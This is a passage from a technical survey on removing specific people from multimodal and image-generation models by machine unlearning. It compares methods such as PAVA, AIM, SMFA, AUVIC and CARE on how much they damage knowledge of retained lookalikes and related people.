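and sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. The importance I adds up four measures of a neuron's activity on a set of examples. One of them is the difference between its average activation on picture questions and on text questions, divided by the sum of the two. Two others make similar comparisons using how often the neuron is active and how strongly, while the fourth measures how much its activity varies.

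These measures indicate only indirectly what information a neuron holds about a person. A neuron that responds equally to a target's face and name would score close to zero on three of the four, even if recalling the target's biography depended on it. Pruning also removes a neuron entirely, so the model loses any neuron it uses for both a target and a retained person.

Liu and colleagues rank MANU first or second among the methods they tested, but later results vary widely across models and benchmarks. When Ko and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-VL, it removed as many correct answers about retained people as about the targets. When Lee and colleagues tried to use it to remove 25 people from LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench, it had almost no effect on either group. It did far better on ReMem, a benchmark that trains models on several photographs of each invented person. The share of LLaVA's answers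 containing the expected keywords fell from 93% to 20% for the targets, but only from 100% to 97% for retained people. The share of neurons pruned may explain some of the differences.

A third approach decides which weight changes to keep after training has finished. Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, call it the Sculpted Memory Forgetting Adapter, or SMFA. They first train the model to refuse questions about the targets, alongside a few retained examples, and record the change in every weight, Δf. Starting again from the original model, they train on the retained examples alone and record a second set of changes, Δa. They then cancel an entry of Δf if it has the opposite sign to the matching entry of Δa and

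|Δf| > kρ|Δa|

where ρ is the overall size of Δf divided by that of Δa, and k is 5. Suppose ρ is 1 and retention would raise a weight by 0.01. A forgetting change of −0.08 is cancelled, because it opposes retention and exceeds 0.05. Changes of −0.03 and +0.08 stay.

To test SMFA, Zeng and colleagues built S-MLLMUn Bench, which has 1,000 invented people, each with a synthetic face, a biography and a medical photograph of an eye. Questions about the same images test both memorised facts and ordinary understanding. The unlearning method gets only as many retained examples as it has targets. For the table, a language model scored LLaVA-OneVision-7B out of 10 with 5% of the people removed. The facts in the table are those the model should recall from a picture.

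| Model | Image understanding | Facts about targets | Facts about retained people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 7.64 | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| Before unlearning | 7.59 | 7.48 | 7.69 |
| MANU | 6.46 | 3.95 | 3.80 |
| Refusal training | 6.57 | 4.77 | 6.03 |
| SMFA | 7.17 | 4.73 | 6.56 |

SMFA and refusal training forgot almost equally, so their two other scores can be compared directly, and SMFA did less damage to both. It did so with changes across the whole network rather than in selected layers. But its forgetting was partial, since a model that had never learned the profiles scored 1.46 on the targets.

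The cancelling step also reverses some of the forgetting. ROUGE-L on facts recalled from pictures fell by 0.364 for the targets and 0.219 for retained people without the step, and by 0.216 and 0.083 with it. The damage per unit of forgetting therefore dropped from 0.60 to 0.38, so the step makes unlearning more selective, though by less than the retained score alone suggests.

After MANU or refusal training, the model became much worse at understanding the eye images in the targets' profiles, while its understanding of the portraits changed little, which resemblance between faces cannot explain. More likely, the model had learned to refuse questions about anything in a target's record, or its understanding of this unusual kind of image was already fragile.

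### Editing the vision encoder instead

AIM, by the same five researchers as PAVA, changes only the vision encoder and largely preserves the model's perception. If the encoder's high Fisher overlap made it a bad place to edit, changing it should ruin that perception. Lee and colleagues began with the clusters described in the first section, in which identity questions group by person and visual questions by type.

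They then checked whether fine-tuning had created this structure. The original LLaVA already separated the two kinds of question faintly. Along the main direction in which the representations varied, the ratio of variation between the two kinds to variation within them was 1.52, and it rose to 19.38 after fine-tuning on the invented people. The grouping by person was entirely learned, since identity questions about photographs of people the model had never seen did not form clear clusters by person.

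The structure is weaker evidence about where to edit than it may seem, because it was strong only in the decoder's last layer, just before the answer. Agreement between the clusters and the people, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 there but 0.48 at layer 24 and 0.29 at layer 12. Layer 12 is in the band where Ko and colleagues found that faces take effect. The last layer probably reflects which person's facts the model is about to give, regardless of where in the network it retrieved them.

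A pilot experiment provides better support for working on the image side. Lee and colleagues kept every weight fixed and learned a pattern to add to a photograph's pixels so that the model answered four identity questions with "I don't know". LLaVA then also refused all the identity questions not used in training, but only 10% of the visual ones. Only 63.3% of its other visual answers kept their original meaning. With the pattern, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 85% of the new identity questions and none of the visual ones, and 85.2% of its visual answers kept their meaning.

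AIM builds this effect into the model in two stages. The first learns a single pattern T for all the targets' photographs. Its loss rewards refusals, keeps the pattern small and makes it shift every photograph's representation in a similar direction. The second trains the encoder so that an ordinary photograph of a target produces the representation that it previously produced with T added. Each step changes the weights by

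−η(F_all − F_targets)⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the matching loss and η the step size. F_all records how much each weight affects the representations of everyone in the original fine-tuning, and F_targets records the same for the targets. Their difference belongs to the retained people. In practice, AIM keeps one number per weight, so the inverse is just a division, and weights that matter more to retained people move less.

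AIM therefore needs no retained photographs when the request arrives, but someone must have computed F_all while everyone's photographs were still available, so AIM can't be used on most existing models. The decoder also keeps the target's biography, so a user can still get it by typing the name. Chen and colleagues put trainable adapters on the vision side as well.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, AIM caused little collateral forgetting but also little forgetting of the targets. After 25 people were unlearned, ROUGE-L fell from 0.602 to 0.495 for the targets and from 0.554 to 0.523 for the retained people. Multiple-choice accuracy on Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 68.0% to 53.6% for the targets and from 69.0% to 66.4% for the retained people.

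The perception result is the strongest evidence against ruling out the encoder. When Lee and colleagues asked about visible features in the targets' photographs, 82.7% of LLaVA's answers kept their meaning after AIM, compared with 66.2% after NPO, 33.3% after MMUnlearner's method and zero after gradient ascent. High overlap may indicate a risk that a careful update can avoid. But AIM's update was mild, and a stronger one might have done more damage. The single-layer encoder edit by Cai, Tan and Asif noticeably weakened perception on one of two tests.

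### Encoder against decoder

PAVA and AIM have one test in common, in which both teams removed the same people from LLaVA-1.5-7B using ReMem. The scores measure how often an answer contained the expected keywords, except in the last column, which gives ROUGE-L for the retained people.

| Method and source | Targets | Targets in new photographs and questions | Retained people | ROUGE-L on retained people |
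|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning, both sources | 93% | 93% | 100% | 1.00 |
| PAVA, Ko and colleagues | 37% | 38% | 96% | 0.81 |
| AIM, Lee and colleagues | 30% | 45% | 77% | 0.88 |
| Gradient difference, Ko and colleagues | 33% | 35% | 91% | 0.82 |
| Gradient difference, Lee and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 48% | 0.45 |

PAVA kept many more of the retained facts, while AIM kept more of their wording. AIM forgot slightly more on the familiar photographs and slightly less on new ones. The decoder edit looks safer by keywords, which track facts better than ROUGE-L does, but this comparison is weak evidence. In the last two rows, the same method on the same benchmark kept 91% of the retained facts in one paper and 48% in the other, even though the teams overlapped. Training settings made a bigger difference here than the choice between encoder and decoder.

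AIM's mistakes also show what collateral forgetting looks like when it comes from the encoder. When asked about the education of Amira Hassan, who has a doctorate and was not meant to be forgotten, the altered model answered that "Isabella Rodriguez" had finished high school. The answer was fluent and on topic, but the model had misidentified her.

*MMUnlearner* comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it applies one method to different parts of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figures are multiple-choice accuracy on picture questions.

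| Part changed | Targets | Retained people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 45.2% | 47.4% |
| Language model and projector | 30.4% | 43.2% | 46.5% |
| Vision encoder | 33.6% | 42.4% | 38.3% |
| All parts | 31.2% | 44.2% | 46.7% |

For retained people, it hardly mattered which part of the model was edited. For celebrities, whom the model knew before the fine-tuning, editing the encoder alone lowered performance by about 9 points, while editing the language side lowered it by about 1. The weight masks may explain this gap, because the set P contained invented people but no celebrities. If so, editing the encoder need not make the model forget celebrities, as long as examples or a statistic protect them. This is consistent with AIM, which reduced accuracy on celebrities only from 52.4% to 51.3% in LLaVA.

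Changing the encoder should not affect questions without a picture. Yet when only the encoder was changed, accuracy on text questions fell from 38.4% to 33.0% for the targets and from 54.9% to 51.1% for celebrities. Either the evaluation passed some image through the encoder even for text questions, or differences of 4 or 5 points can arise for reasons unrelated to the edit. In the second case, only the loss on picture questions about celebrities is large enough to attribute to the edit with much confidence.

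### Steering without changing any weights

One of the cleanest separations of targets from retained people comes from a method that edits neither part. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMEraser*, leave the weights fixed and alter the decoder's activations while it answers, a technique called activation steering. They start from a direction d in the activations that is associated with refusing to answer, which they obtain by comparing cases where the model refuses with cases where it complies. For an activation h, the altered version is

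h + λWPh

The matrix P removes the part of h that lies in the span of the retained examples' activations. For a retained example, Ph is therefore zero and the model answers as before. For a target, W maps Ph to a vector close to d, and λ sets how strongly the model is pushed towards refusal.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 67.2% to 19.2% for the targets, but only from 66.2% to 65.9% for retained people. Accuracy on celebrities changed by at most 0.01 percentage points. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 11.2% for the targets and from 45.2% to 43.5% for retained people.

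Almost all of this selectivity comes from recognising which inputs concern a target, rather than from the refusal direction itself. When Ding and colleagues applied the direction to every input, accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL dropped to 13.3% for retained people and 4.1% for celebrities. PAVA has no such recognition mechanism, and its layers handle facts about everyone, which may be why it still damages retained people.

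This protection has drawbacks. Steering needs activations from a retain set, and the more directions those activations occupy, the less room there is to separate the targets. It doesn't guarantee protection for a person whose activations were left out, and a close neighbour of a target would probably be partly steered too. Steering also fails to catch some inputs about the targets. On Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on the targets was still 38.4% with altered photographs and rephrased questions, twice the figure for the original ones. Most importantly, steering is refusal rather than unlearning in Yoon and colleagues' terms, because the facts remain in the weights and anyone who runs the model without steering can recover them.

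### How to settle the question

PAVA and AIM differ in the part of the network they edit, but also in their losses, the information they keep about other people and how much they forget. A decisive experiment would vary only the part edited. It would use the same loss and form of protection on the vision encoder, the projector, the decoder's attention, several bands of its feed-forward layers and the whole network in turn. Researchers would edit each part at a range of strengths and compare the damage at equal levels of forgetting, repeating the runs to show how much the results vary by chance. They would need to test forgetting with questions that give the person's name as well as questions that show the face, because otherwise an encoder edit would get credit for sparing facts it could not have removed.

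The models would also have to differ in how they learned the people. One could learn them through changes to the encoder, another through the decoder's attention and a third through its feed-forward layers. If the best place to edit depended on where the learning took place, PAVA's layers would be a product of the fine-tuning and a poor guide to people learned in the original training. If editing the feed-forward layers worked best in every case, the case for locating identities there would be much stronger. Running everything both with and without a retain set would test whether location matters mainly when there are no retained examples to train on, as the Qwen3-VL results suggest.

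Average scores would not be enough, because the two kinds of edit may harm different people. An encoder edit should mostly affect people who look like the target, as when the model mistook Amira Hassan for someone else. A decoder edit may do more harm to people with a similar profession or life story. None of the published results for these methods separate the retained people into these groups.

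## Which retained people must be protected, and when protection fails

Several of the methods that did the least damage in earlier tests had access to data about other people. Local Teacher Distillation, from *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, needs retained examples that resemble the target. Some researchers therefore want providers to identify the people most at risk from a removal and protect them during unlearning. Others object to methods that depend on data about other people.

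### Who counts as a neighbour, and who has their data

*Opt-Out* (2024) argued early on for protecting a target's neighbours when unlearning from text models. General text may not teach a model to separate the target's facts from related ones, so the method builds its retain set from people connected with the target. For each target, it takes ten widely read Wikipedia pages about people, all of which link to the target's page and are linked from it. This selects people by association and fame, so it could miss an obscure person who looks just like the target.

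*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of neighbour in text unlearning: people directly linked to the target, people of the same sort (for a Renaissance historian, other Italian historians of the period), and questions with similar wording. According to earlier work it describes, similar wording matters most, so unlearning the answer to "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" could damage the answer to the same question about Donald Trump. With photographs, people whose faces resemble the target's may be a fourth kind.

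Ko and colleagues, who designed PAVA to work without retained people, argue that a broad and representative retain set is rarely available when deletion requests arrive, and that building one from the training data raises privacy concerns much like those behind the request. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024) adds that the most useful data, which come from the areas that unlearning affects most, are also hard to collect. The benchmarks in *CURaTE* (2026) come with retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples, but a provider would have to assemble its own before acting on a request, which would delay the unlearning.

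These objections are weaker for public figures, whose photos anyone can collect, than for private individuals. For example, a company that removes a former employee from a model trained on staff photos would need to keep using photos of the remaining staff.

The size of the retain set may matter less than whom it covers. In an experiment on text models, *RA²* (2026) cut its retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25 and repeated them more often to compensate. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 56.0 with 25 passages and 56.6 with 500. A small set can evidently protect general knowledge, but this experiment does not show that it would protect a particular person who resembles the target.

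Unlearning can also expose the people who remain. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks, exact retraining lets an attacker reconstruct almost the whole dataset through deletion requests alone. The attacker needs to control only a few entries, a number that can grow very slowly with the size of the dataset. To see how deletions can leak information, suppose a service publishes the median of five real salaries and two absurdly high ones added by an attacker. The median is one real person's salary, and it changes to another real person's when the attacker withdraws both false entries.

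*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that membership inference attacks, which guess whether an example was in the training data, succeeded more often on retained examples after unlearning than before. The proposed explanation is that unlearning updates fit the model more closely to the retained data, widening the gap between retained and unseen examples. If so, repeatedly training on a target's neighbours could preserve what the model has learned about those neighbours but also make it easier to tell that their data were used.

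*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) treats the target's data as the more urgent risk. It notes that laws like the General Data Protection Regulation let a provider keep the target's data temporarily to unlearn them. It proposes deleting those data immediately and unlearning with the retain set and information saved during the original training.

### Removing people without retained data

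Simple methods that use only the forget set can fail completely as the number of targets grows. When Lee and colleagues removed 10% of the people in MLLMU-Bench from LLaVA-1.5-7B, gradient ascent and NPO reduced accuracy to zero on the targets, the retained people and the celebrities. AIM, which uses a statistic saved before any unlearning request arrives, lowered accuracy on the retained people only from 38.6% to 38.5%, but it lowered accuracy on the targets only from 43.2% to 39.2%. Gradient difference, which uses a retain set, left accuracy at 36.1% on the retained people and 34.4% on the targets.

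A retain set did not guarantee protection either. On ReMem, after the same share of people had been removed, a model treated with gradient ascent and a KL penalty gave the expected keywords for 5.2% of questions about retained people, compared with 22.1% for the method from *MMUnlearner* and 78.8% for AIM. The first two models forgot the targets completely, but the AIM model still gave the keywords for 38.3% of questions about them.

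*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that an unlearning method with only the model and the forget set cannot, in general, come close to the retrained model and still be useful. For example, a "model" that stores only the largest number in its training data would store 9 whether it was trained on 5 and 9 or on 2 and 9. After a request to delete the 9, retraining would give 5 in the first case and 2 in the second, but the stored 9 does not indicate which is right.

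The result does not rule out forget-only unlearning for every model, because the retained data can be recovered from a model that memorises its whole dataset. It also concerns agreement with retraining, which is a stricter goal than those of PAVA or ViKeR. For ViKeR, Cai and colleagues used unlabelled photographs of celebrities instead of a retain set.

### AUVIC and the choice of names

AUVIC, the method that Chen and colleagues tested on VCUBench, protects selected people while it removes the target. It trains two networks against each other. The generator makes small changes to a photograph that encourage the model to name the target, and the model learns not to name the target even then. The objective is

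min over θ, max over φ of the average of L_f + λL_p + βL_c

where θ stands for the model's trainable weights and φ for the generator's. The forgetting loss L_f is high when any token of the target's name scores highly on the altered picture. The protection loss L_p is high when the names of protected people score poorly. The consistency loss L_c is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the altered picture and for the original one. The weights λ and β set the importance of the last two terms.

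A frozen CLIP encoder turns each picture into a list of features, which a small generator network uses to change every pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. Chen and colleagues also vary the questions with greetings, rephrasings and distracting text, and put the target's name in front. In the model itself, they update only adapters in the vision encoder.

As written, the generator maximises all three terms, so it also searches for changes that make the model fail to recognise the protected people, which should make the protection harder to break. But the formula for L_p does not specify that the picture shows the person whose name it promotes. Taken literally, it could train the model to answer "Joe Biden" when shown a picture of Trump. Preserving correct recognition would presumably require training on photographs of the protected people too.

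The method selects the people to protect from a list of public figures generated by GPT. For each name, it averages the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the name's tokens before the decoder processes them. It then computes each average's cosine similarity to the target's, adds random noise and converts the results into sampling weights. The people with the highest weights become the anchors, and L_p protects the model's recognition of them. Because of the noise, the anchors occasionally include a less similar person.

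This ranking does not use faces. Melania Trump would probably rank high because she shares a surname with Donald Trump, and an unrelated Donald might too. The embeddings may partly reflect which names appear in similar texts, but they do not show who looks alike, so a lookalike with an unrelated name could go unprotected. A private person who is not on the list could never become an anchor.

With Trump as the target, AUVIC achieved 93.64% target forgetting and 83.17% non-target retention. Single Image Unlearning, the best of the other methods, had almost the same forgetting but only 63.49% retention. Averaged over six targets, AUVIC reached 96.99% forgetting and 75.34% retention. If Trump is one of the six, retention for the other five averaged about 74%, so the Trump result overstates AUVIC's typical retention. The six-target comparison omits Single Image Unlearning.

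Chen and colleagues then removed the two main components, separately and together, with Trump as the target.

| Version of AUVIC | Target forgetting | Non-target retention |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.64% | 83.17% |
| Without anchor sampling | 89.14% | 64.57% |
| Without image perturbations | 83.2% | 60.43% |
| Without either | 27.43% | 75.43% |

The last version has the second-highest retention, but only because it hardly forgot the target. It still named or mentioned Trump in nearly three-quarters of the group photographs. Once the model did forget him, both components helped it recognise other people, with the perturbations adding about 23 points of retention and the anchors about 19. The perturbations' effect is surprising, since only the anchors were designed to protect anyone. Perhaps the altered pictures show more precisely which features to suppress.

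The ablation does not establish that people with similar names are the right ones to protect. Chen and colleagues do not compare choosing anchors by name similarity with choosing them at random or by facial similarity, and they do not report retention separately for anchors and everyone else. Testing all three methods on lookalikes who were never anchors would show whether similarity matters and which kind.

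### Showing the nearest examples more often

*What Should LLMs Forget* chooses neighbours by their representations in the model itself. Its method, adaptive neighbourhood sampling, ranks all retained examples by their distance from the forget set, with the nearest first. An example of rank r then gets the sampling weight

w = 1 + β × max(0, 1 − r/k)

where k is the size of the neighbourhood and β sets how much extra weight it receives. With k at 200 and β at 4, the nearest example has a weight of about 5, the hundredth has a weight of 3, and every example from the two-hundredth onwards has a weight of 1. More distant examples still appear in training, but less often than the near ones.

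Xu and colleagues added this sampling step while using reinforcement learning, with either PPO or GRPO, to make a text-only Llama-3-8B model forget real people. They measured retention on questions about subjects related to the targets. Compared with uniform sampling from the same retain set, the step raised the retention score from 61.6 to 67.7 with PPO and from 65.3 to 71.1 with GRPO, while forgetting changed by at most half a point. This is good evidence that the choice of examples matters, but it recovered only part of the lost retention, since the original model scored 87.6.

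These results are hard to reconcile with those of Dahal and colleagues, who found that random facts worked about as well as related ones, though in a model that had forgotten very little. Nobody has yet tested adaptive sampling with photographs, where the ranking would depend on whether distance was measured in the vision encoder or the decoder.

### Keeping the update away from retained people

Another approach restricts the directions in which the weights can change. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, change only the vision encoder and projector. At each layer, they collect the inputs x that retained pictures produce and calculate

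C = average of x xᵀ

This matrix records how strongly the retained inputs use each direction. The least-used directions form an approximate null space, in which a change should barely affect retained pictures. A low-rank correction to a weight matrix usually has the form BA. Wang and colleagues fill A with the least-used directions, freeze it and train only B. For a typical retained input x, Ax is close to zero, so BAx is too, and the layer's output hardly changes.

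The protection can fail for the people who most need it, because C is an average over all retained people. Suppose 999 retained people produce the input (1, 0), while one retained neighbour and the target both produce (1, 1). The average squared use of the second direction among the retained people is only 0.001, so the method treats that direction as almost unused. An update along it does not change the outputs for the 999, but it changes the neighbour's output as much as the target's.

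The loss adds other forms of protection. A contrastive term pushes the target's representation away from its original position, and a second term pulls it towards the average representation of retained pictures. Two further terms train the model directly on the retained pictures to preserve their representations and the model's answers about them. A provider could in principle calculate C in advance, but it would still have to keep the pictures for these other terms.

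On MLLMU-Bench with LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on pictures of the targets fell from 45.8% to 29.6%, while accuracy on retained people barely changed, from 45.2% to 45.0%. The method protected retained people less well with Qwen2-VL-7B on UMU-Bench, another benchmark for multimodal unlearning. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 40.4% on the targets, from 71.8% to 63.3% on retained people, and from 48.0% to 36.1% on real-world questions with pictures. Text answers did not change in either test because the language decoder was frozen, so the model can still give a target's biography when asked about them by name, as it can after AIM.

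An ablation on MLLMU-Bench suggests that the null-space constraint helps only modestly. Retained accuracy was 43.2% without the constraint, 43.6% with randomly chosen directions and 45.0% with the null space, which also gave slightly better forgetting. Pulling the targets towards the average retained picture, instead of just pushing them away from where they were, had a larger effect, raising retained accuracy from 31.5% to 38.8%.

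### Damaging the neighbours, then repairing them

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, split the retain set into adjacent examples, which are closely related to the forget set, and remote ones. Their algorithm leaves the adjacent examples out of its first stage, because training on them would conflict with forgetting. It raises the loss on the forget set while trying to hold the loss on remote examples at its original level. With d as the change in the remote loss, the first stage minimises

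−L(F) + λd + (μ/2)d²

After each step, λ increases by μd, so the penalty grows while the remote loss is too high and nobody has to find the right weight by trial and error. This stage usually harms the adjacent examples.

The second stage repairs the adjacent examples. It takes the gradient that would improve them and removes any part that would, to a first approximation, change the forget loss or the remote loss. But holding the average forget loss constant does not guarantee that every image stays forgotten. Suppose two forgotten images each have a loss of 4, and repair changes these to 0.1 and 7.9. The average is still 4, but the model recognises the first image again.

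To prevent this, Cheng and colleagues compare the whole distribution of losses with the one at the end of the first stage. They sort both lists and calculate the Wasserstein-2 distance,

W₂ = √(average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the i-th smallest losses in the two lists. In the example, W₂ is 3.9, so a penalty on it would discourage the change.

The algorithm was tested on CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 that sorts the 100 kinds of image into 20 broad groups. "Aquarium fish" was removed from the fish group, which left the other four kinds as neighbours. The table gives accuracy on new images. SCRUB and DELETE are existing unlearning methods that use the original model as a teacher.

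| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.0% | 80.0% | 85.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0% | 59.0% | 80.6% |
| SCRUB | 7.0% | 54.8% | 75.4% |
| DELETE | 0.7% | 2.8% | 82.1% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

DELETE left the model almost unable to recognise the other fish, but its average accuracy over all 99 retained kinds would still be about 79%, compared with 85% before unlearning. The two-stage algorithm removed the aquarium fish nearly as well and lowered accuracy on the other fish by less than 2 points. Without the Wasserstein penalty, accuracy on the other fish rose to 87.0%, but the model again recognised 18.9% of the aquarium fish images it had trained on.

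This success is suppression rather than strict unlearning, because a retrained model would probably still put many aquarium fish in the right group. Cheng and colleagues say they aim to reduce performance on the forget set as far as possible.

The same study also tested faces, but not identities. A model sorted photographs of celebrities by sex and by whether the person was smiling. The forget set consisted of unsmiling women who were neither young nor wearing glasses, and the other unsmiling women were the neighbours. With the two-stage algorithm, accuracy on new photographs fell from 81.4% to 25.5% for the forget set and from 89.9% to 75.1% for the neighbours. Gradient ascent reduced both to zero, so the two-stage algorithm clearly helped, but it did not repair all the damage. It also needed labels to identify the neighbours, which a provider removing one person would not have.

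### When no small step can satisfy both demands

*How Hard Can It Be?* proves when a single small update must damage the retain set. Let g_f be the gradient of the average loss on the forget set and g_r the gradient of the average loss on the retain set. The hardness measure is their inner product,

κ = g_r · g_f

which is large when the changes that make the model worse on the targets also make it worse on retained people. An update Δw has to meet three conditions:

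- g_f · Δw ≥ Q, so the forget loss rises by at least Q
- g_r · Δw ≤ 0, so the retain loss does not rise
- ‖Δw‖ ≤ R, so the step is small

If Q is no more than R‖g_f‖, the largest rise that such a step can produce, the three conditions are incompatible exactly when

κ > ‖g_r‖ × √(‖g_f‖² − Q²/R²)

For example, suppose two gradients in a plane each have length 1, steps are measured in units that make R equal to 1, and Q is 0.5. The threshold is then √0.75, or about 0.87. If g_f points to the right, along (1, 0), an update has to move at least 0.5 to the right.

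If g_r is at 60 degrees to g_f, κ is 0.5, well below the threshold. The step (0.5, −0.87) raises the forget loss by 0.5 and lowers the retain loss by 0.5. If g_r is at 20 degrees, κ is 0.94 and no step works. The best available step is still (0.5, −0.87), but it raises the retain loss by 0.17.

Requiring less forgetting can remove the conflict. With Q at 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.98, and the step (0.2, −0.98) lowers the retain loss even when the gradients are only 20 degrees apart. In this setting, the demands conflict whenever the sine of the angle between the gradients is smaller than Q. The retain loss rises with every increase in the forget loss, however small, only if the two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

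The accompanying algorithm, HAMU, calculates κ at each step, chooses the least harmful update that achieves the required forgetting, and stops when κ passes the threshold. In tests on CIFAR-10, the forget set ranged from images of a single class to a random mixture of all classes. Estimated hardness had a correlation of 0.994 with the share of mixed images. With a complete mixture and the stopping rule turned off, even HAMU harmed performance on the retained images. Hardness also rose during unlearning, so a removal that began without conflict could run into one later.

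A provider could use κ as a warning, but κ is based on the average retain loss. An update can lower that average while harming a lookalike, as long as the loss falls enough for other people. To check for harm to a particular lookalike, the provider would need that person's gradient, and therefore some of their data.

### A local limit is not a universal one

The theorem covers one step from the model's current weights, using a linear approximation of the losses, so it does not rule out success over several steps. The algorithm by Cheng and colleagues allows damage to the neighbours in its first stage and repairs most of it in the second. A rule against any harmful step would exclude this approach. A retrained model also has no collateral forgetting by definition, however large κ is for the original model. When κ exceeds the threshold, the provider can aim for less forgetting at each step,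 use a different sequence of steps or retrain.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) claims more broadly that if a concept in an image generator is entangled with its neighbours, no method can both erase it perfectly and preserve the neighbours perfectly. This claim isn't limited to small steps, but perfect erasure is a different standard from the strict definition of unlearning. A generator retrained without the concept would meet the strict definition, but it might still combine what it learned from the neighbours into something like the erased concept, and so fall short of perfect erasure.

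Another limit applies only to fixed linear operations. *SCOPE* (2026) proves that when forgotten and retained classes overlap in a classifier's representations, no such operation can erase the forgotten classes without affecting the retained ones. An operation applied only to inputs detected as belonging to the forgotten classes can avoid this limit. The damage then depends largely on how often retained inputs are misidentified as forgotten ones, which for faces would be most likely with lookalikes.

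## Evidence from image generators and image-text matching models

When LLaVA forgot Joe Biden along with Donald Trump, the cause could have been either the resemblance or the association between the two men. Researchers can separate these explanations more easily in other multimodal models, because some image generators receive only a person's name and others only a face, while CLIP can sort people into social categories without naming anyone.

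### From a name to a picture

Stable Diffusion, the open text-to-image model used in much of this work, starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of a few dozen steps until a picture remains. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into one representation per token, and cross-attention layers use these representations to shape the picture. Each token supplies a key, which helps determine where in the picture it has an effect, and a value, which determines what it adds there. In a prompt for a portrait of Marilyn Monroe, the values for her name make the face look like hers.

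If damage can spread through shared names, erasing one person should harm others with the same name. *MACE* (2024) reports such a case after erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion at once. Bill Murray was hard to preserve, which the paper attributes to the first name he shares with Bill Clinton, who was on the list. *Set You Straight* (2025) used the same list and had similar trouble with John Lennon, because the list included John Wayne. Lennon and Wayne do not look much alike, so resemblance is an unlikely explanation. But these are two examples, and erasing someone else on the list could have contributed to the damage. Cai, Tan and Asif saw a related effect with objects. After they removed the phrase "avocado chair" from Stable Diffusion, the model also became worse at drawing avocados and chairs.

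*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) compared resemblance with association more systematically. The researchers erased one concept from Stable Diffusion, then used CLIP to check whether the model still generated another that either looks similar (cat and tiger) or often appears in the same phrase (sun and moon). The table gives the accuracy for the concepts that were meant to be kept.

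| Erasure method | Similar-looking objects | Concepts paired in speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 86.1% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 57.5% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 64.6% |

Erasing a concept harmed associated concepts about as much as similar-looking ones, and more under Receler. The two kinds of relation overlap somewhat, since the sun and moon are associated but also look a little alike. The choice of method mattered more than the kind of relation, and concepts of either kind lost only about 2 points under UCE. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) reports even more encouraging results, with minimal effects on other concepts for every method but one. Its tests included celebrities but covered only simple cases.

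The damage also depends on how well the model could draw a concept before the erasure. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* found that damage is not mutual and mostly stays among related concepts. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the model drew correctly only about 60% of the time before any erasure. They got worse whichever concept the researchers erased. If the same is true of people, removing anyone could harm the model's depictions of a person it already draws poorly, whether or not the two look alike.

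### Removing Marilyn Monroe but keeping Tom Cruise

AdaVD, from *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024), changes the values in cross-attention while the model is drawing. Let t be the value recorded for the target's name and v the value at the same position in a new prompt. AdaVD replaces v with

v − δ × (⟨t, v⟩ / ⟨t, t⟩) × t

which subtracts the part of v that points along t. The gate δ stays close to zero unless v and t point in similar directions.

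Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that t also contains what the target has in common with other people, such as the general structure of a face. Their method, CARE, records the values b of a few retained concepts, called anchors, and replaces t in the subtraction with

d = (C + γI)⁻¹t, where C = average of b bᵀ

The direction d contains little of what the anchors use heavily. A smaller γ protects the anchors more, and a very large γ reduces CARE to AdaVD.

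Suppose the first coordinate represents general face structure and the second represents what is particular to Monroe. Let t be (1, 1), every anchor be (1, 0) and γ be 0.2, so d is about (0.83, 5). With the gate fully open, AdaVD changes a bystander's value from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), while CARE changes it to (0.97, −0.16). AdaVD changes Monroe's own value to (0, 0), while CARE changes it to (0.81, −0.14), which keeps most of the general face structure but not what is particular to Monroe.

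Upman and colleagues removed three celebrities from Stable Diffusion, one at a time. For the target, they measured how well the pictures still matched the name, using a CLIP score, which was between 27.7 and 30.8 before removal. For the bystanders, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of pictures differs from the original model's. Lower scores are better on both measures.

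| Target and method | Target's CLIP score | FID: Lee | Monroe | M. Trump | Hathaway | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee, AdaVD | 20.67 | – | 6.68 | 5.08 | 6.39 | 13.11 |
| Bruce Lee, CARE | 18.42 | – | 3.29 | 4.37 | 5.07 | 5.89 |
| Marilyn Monroe, AdaVD | 19.87 | 7.88 | – | 4.46 | 5.43 | 9.33 |
| Marilyn Monroe, CARE | 17.73 | 5.92 | – | 4.36 | 5.01 | 4.53 |
| Melania Trump, AdaVD | 23.28 | 7.32 | 6.86 | – | 6.52 | 5.74 |
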